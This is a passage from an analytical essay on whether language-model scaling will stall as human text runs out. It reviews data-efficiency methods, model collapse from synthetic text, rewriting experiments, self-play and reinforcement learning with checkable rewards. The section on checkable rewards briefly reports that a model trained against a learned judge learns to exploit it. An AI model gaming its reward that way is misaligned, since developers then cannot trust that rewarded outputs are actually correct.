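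Patel and Han point out that research on models mattered mainly because it made large runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Experiments with small models can't measure this benefit.

The factor of 12 is also a reduction in compute, and the reduction in text would be smaller. Under Chinchilla's recipe, text grows with the square root of compute, so 12 times the compute corresponds to about 3.5 times the text. Even this may not help with a shortage, because much of the gain came from collecting more of the web and picking out its best pages, and a developer who already needs every usable page can't be as selective. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a similar gain, equivalent to training on unfiltered text with 4.7 times the compute, but its default filter kept only a tenth of the tokens.

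Patel and Han conclude that if better data has been the main source of progress in pretraining, and the web is no longer growing fast enough to supply it, then progress depends on how well synthetic data works. They have no particular reason to expect it to fail, but they did not test it. They also mention an argument by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI could automate data selection early, since a program can try a selection, train a small model and measure the result.

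### Adding up the gains

The table estimates how much extra text each method might be worth, starting from the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens. I leave out filtering because the stock figure already accounts for it, and I leave out private messages for the legal reasons above.

| Method | Equivalent increase in text | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Much larger models on the same text | up to 10 times | Needs more than 100 times the compute, then levels off |
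| Weight decay, ensembles and further repetition | about 5 times | Measured on 200 million tokens, and overlaps with the repeats already in the stock |
| Hiding some of the input | 1.3 times | Measured on 200 to 400 million tokens |
| Better models, if the gain of 2019 to 2025 recurs | 1.9 times | Measured on small models |
| Images and video | up to 4 times | Assumes they teach as much as text |

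If the first four gains multiplied in full, they would increase the effective stock about 120-fold. That is roughly what a run of 4 × 10³² FLOP would need, and far more than a run of 4 × 10²⁸ would. Adding images and video raises the total to about 500-fold, still only a quarter of the skeptic's requirement. The real total is probably much lower, since several of these methods reduce the same overfitting and nobody has combined them at scale.

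The word "only" in premise 4 is therefore about right for a target of 10³⁵ FLOP. No plausible combination of ordinary methods would supply 1,900 times the stock, so synthetic data, self-play or a new kind of network would have to make up the difference. For a target a few orders of magnitude lower, ordinary methods might be enough.

They would also delay the shortage. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, following Chinchilla's recipe would take about 2.2 times as much text each year. A 120-fold gain would cover that growth for about six years after the stock ran out, or until the mid-2030s. By then a training run would take several hundred thousand times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra did, so chips, electricity or money could easily limit training before text does.

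## Synthetic text: when it helps and when it degrades a model

A developer who has used up the good human text can have a model write more. Developers have used a great deal of model-written text since 2023, when a common fear was that it would slowly ruin the models trained on it. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) calls rewritten documents a standard ingredient of pretraining data. It is less clear how far model-written text can stretch a limited supply of human text.

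### Four practices with one name

The term "synthetic data" covers four practices, and a result about one often doesn't apply to the others.

In rewriting, a model restates a human document, such as a web page, in another form, for example in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. The facts come from the document, and the model supplies the wording and arrangement. In invention, the model starts from little more than a topic, as when it writes a textbook chapter on photosynthesis from a one-line prompt. The model then supplies the facts from memory, along with its mistakes.

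The other two terms describe which model writes the text. In distillation, a weaker model trains on a stronger model's output. In self-training, a model trains on its own output or an earlier version's. Both categories overlap with rewriting and invention, and in most rewriting experiments the model that writes the text is stronger than the one trained on it.

Distillation can't relieve a data shortage at the frontier, because the best model has no stronger model to learn from. It mainly helps weaker models catch up. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) cites findings that a teacher model's text can be up to seven times as effective as real text, but that the student's performance soon converges to the teacher's. Even a large gain from text written by a much stronger model is therefore weak evidence about the frontier. A model that only invents text is limited by what it already knows.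 The remaining options for a frontier model are training on text rewritten by a model no stronger than itself, and self-training in which something outside the model checks the output.

### How a model collapses

Model collapse is the gradual loss of variety and accuracy when each generation of models trains on the output of the one before. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) traces it to three sources of error that build up over the generations: each model trains on only a finite sample, it may be unable to represent the true pattern exactly, and its training may not find the best fit.

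Sampling error alone is enough to cause collapse. Suppose we draw 100 samples from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1, and use their mean and variance to define a new normal distribution. We then draw 100 samples from the new distribution, fit a third, and continue. The samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true mean, so their average squared distance from their own mean is, in expectation, only 99 per cent of the true variance. The expected variance therefore falls by 1 per cent a generation, to about 0.90 after ten generations and 0.37 after 100.

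Rare values disappear first. In the original distribution, about one sample in 370 lies more than three units from the centre. If the variance fell to 37 per cent of its original value and the centre stayed the same, fewer than one sample in a million would lie that far out.

A standard correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100, removes the bias and keeps the expected variance at 1. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still collapses to zero eventually, with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and equal percentage falls and rises leave a net loss. For example, a fall of 10 per cent followed by a rise of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent of the variance. After 100 generations, a typical run has about 36 per cent of its original variance, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average at 1.

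Words can vanish in a similar way. If a rare word is missing from one generation's sample, the next model never learns it and can't bring it back. Using a simple model of word frequencies, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) showed in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that a word appearing m times in the original text survives k generations with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−m/k). For a word that appears ten times, that is at least 63 per cent after ten generations and at least 9.5 per cent after 100. A word that appears 1,000 times is almost certain to survive 100 generations. In the bell-curve example, the time the variance takes to shrink also grows roughly in proportion to sample size. With trillions of tokens, sampling error alone would take a very long time to do much damage to anything but the rarest material.

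Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it (trained it further after pretraining) on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave it each block of 64 tokens from the collection and had it write the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation on that dataset and repeated the process.

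When later generations of the model saw none of the original text, perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28, or by about 0.34 nats of loss. When each generation kept a random 10 per cent of the original text, the damage was minor. The models wrote using beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so it may have removed unusual wording faster than random sampling would. The experiment is good evidence that careless recycling harms a small model, but no developer trains a leading model this way.

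### Adding synthetic text instead of replacing human text

In Shumailov's harsher test each generation's output replaced the human text, whereas a real developer would keep the human text and add to it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two policies. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories, had each generation write a new set of the same size, and trained the next generation from scratch. Loss on the original kind of story rose when new stories replaced old ones. When the stories accumulated, it stayed level or fell. (The "real" stories in this experiment were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

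They explained the result with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation's data replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of error, so after n generations the error is n times the first model's. If the data accumulates, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data, and its noise adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error. The first model's error is then multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, a sum that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, replacement multiplies the error by 100 and accumulation by about 1.63.

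The original data has to stay in the mixture. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models on ever larger datasets that were wholly synthetic, the models still got worse, though more slowly. Accumulation also worked less well for image models. Their error kept rising slowly, and the faces they generated lost details such as glasses.

In this theory, the damage from synthetic data is limited, but the data never makes a model better than the first one, which trained on real data alone. This is because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never falls below 1.

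Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic result, also using regression. They asked whether error keeps falling as the dataset grows, if a fixed share of it is synthetic. With plenty of data, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of quantities the model must estimate, σ² is the noise in the data, p is the synthetic share and c² measures how far the synthetic answers are from the real ones. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows but the second does not, so even a synthetic share of 1 per cent eventually stops progress.

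However, the floor is much lower when only a small share of the data is synthetic. At 1 per cent it is 0.0001c², a ten-thousandth of the floor for purely synthetic data, and at 30 per cent it is 0.09c². A developer would notice the floor only after the rest of the error had fallen to a similar level. In a test with small GPT-2 models, synthetic stories slowed the fall in loss. Dohmatob and colleagues expected this to lead to a plateau at larger scale.

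The two theories are compatible, because an error can stay within a limit over many generations without ever approaching zero. Other papers also conclude that the training mixture must keep some human text. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) finds that, in a simple statistical model, training on synthetic data alone always ends in collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) calculates that preventing it takes more human data than earlier work implied.

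But all of these theories treat synthetic data as a flawed copy of real data, so in them it can at best do no harm. A rewritten web page differs because its content comes from a human document, and the original can stay in the training set.

### The argument from information

There is a more general reason to doubt synthetic text, which is that a model can't create knowledge it lacks. The argument has four steps:

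1. Everything a model knows about the world comes from its training text.
2. Whatever it writes depends only on that knowledge, its prompt and random choices.
3. Processing a text can't add information about the world that the text describes.
4. A model trained on the result therefore can't learn anything that the original text could not have taught it.

Step 3 is a theorem, the data processing inequality. The error is in step 4, because the theorem covers what an ideal learner with unlimited computing power could extract from data, and a real model extracts far less. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, yet someone who has only read the rules plays badly. A book of worked positions adds no information in the theorem's sense, but it would help that player a lot. Similarly, one article may say that a plant contains a certain compound, and another that the compound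 thins the blood. A model that reads each article once may never connect the two facts, but it could learn the connection from a third text that states it.

*Continually self-improving AI* applies this idea to pretraining. Models usually learn from one document at a time, so they miss much of what connects related documents. The paper's method trains a model on those connections, then uses it to write new documents that contain them.

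Roberts and colleagues tested the argument directly by restricting the training data of the model that writes the synthetic text. They limited models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters to 5 billion tokens of web pages. For each model, they pretrained a rewriting model of the same size on one pass through the same pages and had it rewrite them as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or mathematical explanations. The rewriting model's only outside data was 1,000 sample rewrites from a stronger model, 7 million tokens in all, used to teach it to follow the instructions.

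Models trained only on human pages began to overfit after about three passes. At every model size, models trained on mixtures that included rewrites reached a lower loss on general text than the best run on human pages alone. The rewrites added almost no information to the pages, so they must have helped mainly by making the same information easier to learn.

Step 2 fails whenever something outside the model selects which outputs to keep. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs for a task and only one passes the tests. The tests provide about 10 bits of information by identifying that program. Tramel considers this the main advantage of synthetic code, since a developer can run it and discard what fails.

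The argument does hold for facts that nobody wrote down and no check can reveal. If no one has published a compound's melting point, and it doesn't follow from anything else in the text, rewriting the text will not supply it.

### What rewriting achieves

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, first tested rewriting on ordinary web text at substantial scale. They had Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, rewrite web pages in four styles, from language a toddler could follow to terse academic prose. They then trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on equal parts original and rewritten text. This made pretraining about three times as fast. Average accuracy on eight general tests was 49.4 per cent, compared with 47.3 per cent for a model trained on twice as much real text and no rewrites.

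Those tests were not very sensitive to the amount of text, since a similar model trained on a trillion real tokens scored only 47.4 per cent. Part of the gain may come from format, because the rewritten questions and answers resembled the tests. The models also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary web pages, though better at predicting most other kinds of text.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. At the larger data budgets, training on a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than training on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than on web text. Invented textbooks alone were clearly worse, and a mixture with two-thirds textbooks was worse than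 one with one-third.

Kang and colleagues' results are the clearest evidence that the kind of synthetic text matters. Testing only a single generation, they saw no sign of collapse with rewritten text, but their results for textbook mixtures followed the pattern that collapse theory predicts. A leading developer would probably get a smaller speed-up than they reported, because their comparison was with unfiltered web pages. Rewriting cleans up bad pages, and a developer can get some of that benefit by filtering them out.

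Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, used a more demanding comparison. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of filtered web text, tuning the number of passes and the weight decay, and got a loss of 3.55 on new text from the same source. Adding up to 32 rewritten versions of each page lowered the loss to 3.41, equivalent to having 1.48 times as much human text. By then, the loss had nearly stopped falling.

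Joining the versions of each page into one long document raised the gain to 1.64 times. The best method split each page into pieces and inserted explanations of how each piece led to the next. That was worth 1.80 times as much text, and the gain showed less sign of levelling off.

Llama 3.1 8B generated the synthetic text and is far stronger than the student model, so some of the gain could come from distillation. But when Kim and colleagues made the student five times larger, the gain grew. If distillation were the only cause, a stronger student should have gained less.

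Rewriting also takes compute that could have gone into more training. *RePro* (2025) accounts for this in a test with a 1-billion-parameter model. The comparison model trained for four passes over the best 40 per cent of the same human text, which used as much compute as rewriting and training together. The model trained with rewrites still did better in all five task categories.

### Where self-improvement stops

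A model could improve repeatedly if training on its own rewrites made it better and the improved model then wrote better rewrites. *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation* (Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto, 2025) tested both steps using synthetic continued pretraining, in which a pretrained model trains further on many rewritten versions of a small collection of texts. Llama 3.1 8B both wrote the rewrites and trained on them.

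Training a model on its own rewrites of a text helped with some material. On questions about a collection of long texts, it raised accuracy by 16.6 percentage points, while further training on the originals raised it by at most 3.5. Accuracy was still rising after hundreds of versions of each text. But training on rewrites of anatomy textbooks raised scores on a standard anatomy exam by at most 3 points, while letting the model look up passages in the same books raised them by 12.6. The exam questions were probably not based on those books, so remembering the books better may not have been enough.

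Using a better model to write the rewrites mostly failed to improve the student further. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter writer with an 8-billion one helped the 8-billion student by 3.8 points, but moving to 70 billion parameters added only 1.2. Training the writer on the collection beforehand made no significant difference. If a writer almost nine times larger barely improves the rewrites, a student that is slightly better than before will hardly improve them either. The model therefore gets one useful gain from its own rewrites, and further rounds add little.

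The likely reason is that rewriting is easy. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) finds that the prompt given to the rewriting model matters most, that models above 10 billion parameters aren't always necessary, and that varied output matters more than consistent formatting. Rewriting can therefore take little compute, but a better model won't necessarily produce better training text.

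Self-training without a source document does worse still. Kim and colleagues trained a model on text that an identical model had written freely. This improved a single model, but not the averaged predictions of many models. As the number of models grew, the loss approached 3.32 with self-training and 3.31 without it. Rewriting still helped after the same averaging, so models apparently learn something from rewritten documents that they don't learn from freely written text.

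### Scaling laws for rewritten text

Roberts and colleagues extended the Chinchilla formula to predict how much rewritten text to use. They added a penalty for repeating human text and let the irreducible loss, E, vary with the share of rewritten text. They also counted the compute used for rewriting, which is about four operations per token for each parameter of the rewriting model, compared with the usual six per parameter for training the student model.

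In these experiments, human text was plentiful and a model with 1.7 billion parameters did the rewriting. The best share of rewritten text for predicting general text rose from under 10 per cent at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32 per cent at 10²² FLOP, partly because rewriting takes a smaller share of the compute as the model being trained grows. The loss in a final run with 22 billion parameters was within 1.1 per cent of the prediction, which was extrapolated across a 33-fold increase in compute. Rewriting would account for less than 2 per cent of the compute in that run.

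The 22-billion model averaged 0.983 bits per byte over 16 sources of text, compared with 1.061 for a model trained on human text alone. It also outperformed the model that generated its synthetic training text on 10 of the 16 sources, with about a tenth of that model's training compute. A model trained on synthetic text therefore isn't strictly limited to the ability of the model that generated it.

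But the average makes the gain look broader than it was. About a third of the improvement came from computer code, which was scarce in the human pages but plentiful in the training data of the model that wrote the rewrites. On a standard sample of web pages, the rewrites made almost no difference (0.828 with them and 0.827 without). Much of the benefit in this run therefore probably came from distillation. The gains were also smaller when Roberts and colleagues started from a different collection of human text.

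Other laws are less encouraging. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) turns existing web documents into synthetic mathematics text on a large scale, and Roberts and colleagues report that the gains level off at around 300 billion tokens. They also discuss a law by Qin and colleagues (2026), which predicts that paraphrases stop helping in models above 7 billion parameters. Qin and colleagues based this prediction on models with at most 600 million parameters. The 22-billion run is evidence against the prediction, but it isn't decisive because of where the gains came from.

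### How much the laboratories use

Some developers have disclosed how much synthetic text they use, and Tramel collects the figures:

| Model or dataset | Synthetic text | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (Microsoft, 2024) | about 400 billion tokens | about 40 per cent |
| Nemotron-CC (NVIDIA, 2024) | 1.9 trillion tokens, mostly rewritten web text | 30 per cent |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) | "trillions" of tokens | not given |

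Microsoft's Phi models were an early test of training on synthetic textbooks. Tramel argues that this approach can't scale to trillions of tokens because nobody can list everything a model should know. Later Phi models also used filtered web text. Developers still differ in their use of synthetic text, and Microsoft says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 on human text. The makers of the largest models keep their datasets secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of those models' progress depends on synthetic text.

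The obstacle to rewriting enough text is diminishing returns, not cost. Tramel estimates that a small model running on 2024 chips can rewrite text for $14 to $35 per billion tokens. At that price, the 5.8 × 10¹⁷ tokens required for the skeptic's 10³⁵ FLOP run would cost roughly $8 billion to $20 billion. But that many tokens would amount to 6,000 to 10,000 versions of every good page in existence, and in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, plain rewriting had almost stopped helping at 32 versions.

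The gains they measured are small compared with the shortage of human text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) estimates that human text will cover only about a tenth of what the next frontier models need. On a log scale, a 1.8-fold gain closes about a quarter of that tenfold gap. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, it would cut the excess loss that remains after training on the whole effective stock from 0.0105 nats to about 0.0085, while the skeptic's run would reach 0.0015.

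Larger models may gain more, as they did when Kim and colleagues used a larger student model, and better methods than plain rewriting exist. Rewriting can also help models learn rare facts that barely affect average loss. Tramel cites an experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter model, trained on timelines, concept maps and memory aids made from its sources, matched a 405-billion-parameter model at recalling obscure facts.

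### What failure would look like

If synthetic text fails at the frontier, adding more of it will probably stop helping rather than make models produce gibberish, because a developer who keeps the human text and watches the loss would stop long before that. A developer could detect the lack of improvement by comparing the model with one trained on human text alone. The human-text model should have well-chosen weight decay and number of passes over the data, and as much compute as was used to both write the synthetic text and train on it. The test text should be human writing published after the training data ends, because a test that contained model-written text would reward imitation of the model that wrote it.

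In that comparison, the clearest sign that synthetic text was losing its value would be if the best share of it in the training data fell towards zero in larger runs, where developers need it. That share has risen with compute in the experiments so far. Another sign would be a gain that disappeared once the model trained on the text became better than the model that wrote it, which would mean that the earlier benefit had been distillation.

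Early collapse would raise the loss on rare words, minor languages and obscure subjects before it affected the average loss. Answers to the same prompt would also become more alike from one generation of models to the next. With the kind of floor that Dohmatob and colleagues describe, the loss would instead follow its scaling law for a while and then flatten. Halving the synthetic share of the data would lower that floor to about a quarter of its height.

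## Self-play and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

A model that rewrites human text adds little that the text didn't already imply. Self-play could add more, because the rules of a game or a checking program can show which of a model's attempts worked, even if no document contains that information. The argument that scaling will stall therefore requires both synthetic text and self-play to fail. In 2023, skeptics had good reason to expect self-play to fail, since its famous successes had all been in games.

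### Why self-play worked for AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learned each game from the rules alone, without any human games to study. Its neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Training repeats four steps:

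1. The program plays both sides of a game. Before each move, it searches through promising continuations, using the network as a guide.
2. The rules give the finished game a score of −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win.
3. Training moves the network's estimates towards the actual result, and its move probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred.
4. The updated network plays the next games.

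Searching ahead through possible moves usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training the network to imitate the search improves its first guesses, which in turn helps the search find even better moves. AlphaZero trained this way and overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours. In a later 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew the other 72.

Chess suits self-play unusually well. A computer can apply the rules perfectly with almost no computation, and every game ends with an indisputable result. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the player, because both are the same network. This helps because a beginner who always played a champion would lose every game and never learn which moves were good.

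### The skeptic's objections

The skeptic in *Will scaling work?* doubted that language models could copy this success, because reasoning has no final score and search takes so much compute. AlphaZero's training supports the worry about compute, since it used 5,000 chips to generate games and only 64, of a newer type, to train the network on them. A language model also chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, compared with a few dozen legal moves in chess.

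The believer responded to the problem of the missing score by arguing that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Solving a complicated equation can take hours, but anyone can check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation. A perfect judge makes even a weak model useful, because training can reward its rare successes and discard the rest.

But a judge that is only somewhat better than the model is much less useful. Suppose the model is right 1 per cent of the time, and the judge accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the judge accepts 100 right ones and 495 wrong ones, so about five in six rewards go to wrong answers. For nine in ten rewards to go to right answers, the judge could accept only about one wrong answer in 900. On harder problems, where the model is right less often, the judge would have to be even more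 accurate.

Language models in 2023 were poor at judging their own answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on primary-school mathematics fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one review and 89.0 after two. On common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8 per cent to 38.1, because the review often led it to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Debate between copies of a model was also less accurate than a majority vote among independent responses, scoring 83.0 per cent on the mathematics test against 88.2 when each method used nine responses.

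Accuracy rose when Huang and colleagues used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent on the mathematics test. The researchers gave this result little weight because anyone who already has the answer doesn't need the model. The objection is fair when people are using a model, but it doesn't apply to training. A developer can collect thousands of problems with known answers, train on them, and hope the skill carries over to problems nobody has solved.

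### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards does this on a large scale. OpenAI's o1 showed in September 2024 that the approach worked, but the company kept the details secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own procedure four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how it trained a model called R1-Zero. For each question, the procedure has five steps:

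1. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or a programming task with tests.
2. It writes 16 separate answers, including its reasoning.
3. A program gives each answer 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. (A separate reward covers the format.)
4. The procedure subtracts the average reward of the 16 answers from each reward and divides by their standard deviation.
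5. Training makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely, with a limit on how far the model can change at once.

If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its weight is +3.9, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) points out that the model then doesn't change, however long training continues.

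DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate at this stage, and the checker did not assess its reasoning. Even so, the model's answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches.

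This also answered much of the objection about compute, because R1-Zero writes each answer from start to finish instead of searching a tree of possible thoughts. If one line of reasoning fails, it can try another within the same answer. Pretraining has already made sensible continuations likely, so the model rarely tries the rest of the vocabulary.

OpenAI (2025) reported that performance was still improving after it increased both reinforcement learning compute and the amount of reasoning per answer by another order of magnitude while developing o3. Almost all of the gain came after pretraining, since the base models of o3 and GPT-4o had nearly equal loss.

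DeepSeek avoided using a second model to score reasoning tasks because it found that the model being trained learns to exploit such a judge. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a learned judge only approximates what people want, whereas a test program gives the same result every time and takes almost no compute to run. This method requires tasks with checkable results, and *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) finds that training against a checker does little to improve open-ended answers.

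### Models that also set the tasks

R1-Zero's training wasn't full self-play, because its questions came from outside the model. Models that set their own tasks could matter a lot if good problems with known answers become as scarce as good text.

Andrew Zhao and colleagues built a system of this kind, called Absolute Zero, in 2025. One model invents small programming puzzles and then solves them. For example, it may write a short program and later have to predict the program's output. Running the program shows whether the prediction is right. The model earns a larger reward for inventing puzzles it often gets wrong, but none for puzzles it never solves. This keeps the puzzles near the limit of its ability, so the challenge grows as the model improves, as in chess self-play.

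R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced the same year, has no outside check on its answers. One copy of a model writes mathematics questions, another answers each question several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. As the questions got harder, the share of these majority answers that were actually correct fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the third. Later rounds therefore trained the model on more mistakes, so the gains are unlikely to last for many rounds. AlphaZero never had this problem, because the rules of chess determine the result of a game correctly however strong the players are.

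Absolute Zero's check stays just as accurate as the puzzles get harder, but a model can keep inventing difficult puzzles that have little to do with useful work. Self-play in chess doesn't have this problem, because beating a stronger opponent is itself the goal.

### Does the training add ability?

The skeptic also objected that reinforcement learning had only brought out abilities that models already had. If that is all it can do, the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, and a shortage of text could still stall progress. If it can add new abilities, progress could continue after the text runs out.

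Researchers study the question with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Which of two models scores higher can depend on k. Suppose a base model solves each of two test problems 1 per cent of the time, so its pass@1 is 1 per cent and its pass@100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. After reinforcement learning, it solves one problem half the time and never solves the other, so its pass@1 rises to 25 per cent but its pass@100 falls to about 50 per cent.

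| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model's average pass@k | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 50% |

The trained model is 25 times better for someone who asks once, but it has lost a problem that the base model could solve.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version, with 128 attempts each. On AIME 2024, the base model could eventually solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent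 while pass@256 fell.

The fall in pass@256 probably occurs because rare correct solutions never turn up during training. If a model solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts, a group of 16 answers has about an 85 per cent chance of containing no correct one. Training then has no correct answer to reward on that problem, while rewards on other problems shift the model towards different approaches. By contrast, training on a stronger model's answers raised pass@k at every k that Yue and colleagues tried.

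Lucky guesses seem to explain only a small part of the base models' success at large k. They could matter on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on a test of primary-school mathematics, and for five of the six clear cases on AIME. The base models also succeeded at large k in programming, where guessing almost never passes the tests.

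It is less clear whether the result holds for larger training runs, which Yue and colleagues left open. A project called ProRL trained a model for much longer and reported that it could solve problems its base model could not. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested its successor, ProRL v2, and 19 other released models against the models they started from. Yang splits each gain into three parts:

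- **Finishing** is the gain from answering before the token limit.
- **Reliability** is the gain from being right more often in finished answers.
- **Reach** is the gain on problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the loss on problems that the trained model got wrong in all eight.

Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points. On physics, ProRL v2's whole gain at the token limit it trained with came from finishing more answers. Yang also picked out problems on which the trained models had beaten the starting models with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. The trained models had scored 68 per cent on these and the starting models 44 per cent, but the starting models scored 80 per cent when they could write up to 64,000 tokens. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, just 3.5 per cent held up when Yang took more samples or read the answers.

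*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) also shows that allowing longer answers during training can improve accuracy. When its developers raised the limit on answer length from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, the model's AIME accuracy rose from 55 to 62 per cent within 500 steps and then levelled off. Raising the limit again had a similar effect.

Yang's results don't establish what happens with frontier models. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and all 20 were trained from models that had already learned to reason at length. The definition of reach also excludes any problem that the starting model solved once in eight attempts, even if the trained model solved it every time.

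Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the token choices behind a gain from reinforcement learning, which had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They had the base model write the answers again, but used the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4 per cent of the tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35 per cent.

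With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5 per cent of the problems and the trained model 61.4 per cent, so most of the gain didn't require giving up the base model's variety. The effect of "Alright" suggests that training partly teaches the model to begin in a style that goes with careful solutions. The later choices matter more. Whether making them well counts as a new ability is partly a question of definition, since a strong chess player and a weak one may also agree on most moves and differ on the few that decide the game.

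### Problems just out of reach

The dispute is hard to settle partly because nobody knows exactly what a model learned from a huge collection of web text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by creating all the training data themselves. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty.

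On problems within the original range, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The gains reached 42 percentage points, but disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard.

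This accounts for much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues used standard mathematics and programming tests, which pretraining probably covers heavily, so the base model could already use most of what it had learned when given 128 or more attempts. For reinforcement learning to help, the base model also needs some familiarity with the subject. In another experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue put the same arithmetic into an unfamiliar kind of story. Reinforcement learning carried over to the new stories if they had made up at least 1 per cent of the pretraining data, but not at 0.1 per cent.

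Experiments on combining skills had similar results. *Composition-RL* (2026) made problems in which the answer to one part was needed for the next. Training on two-part problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40 to 69 per cent, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58 to 78. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped with longer chains only if the model had already trained on some two-part examples, not just the separate skills.

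*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports the same failure in models that had seen only one-step tasks. For a model that had also seen two-step examples, reinforcement learning raised pass@64 by 2.1 points, but the advantage had vanished by 512 attempts. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, in many settings, reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already has a reasonable chance of producing good answers.

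*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes an exception. Its base model never solved certain programming tasks, and training that rewarded only complete solutions failed. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, before switching back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, the model completely solved fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks. It then suddenly found the right strategy and eventually solved nearly all of them.

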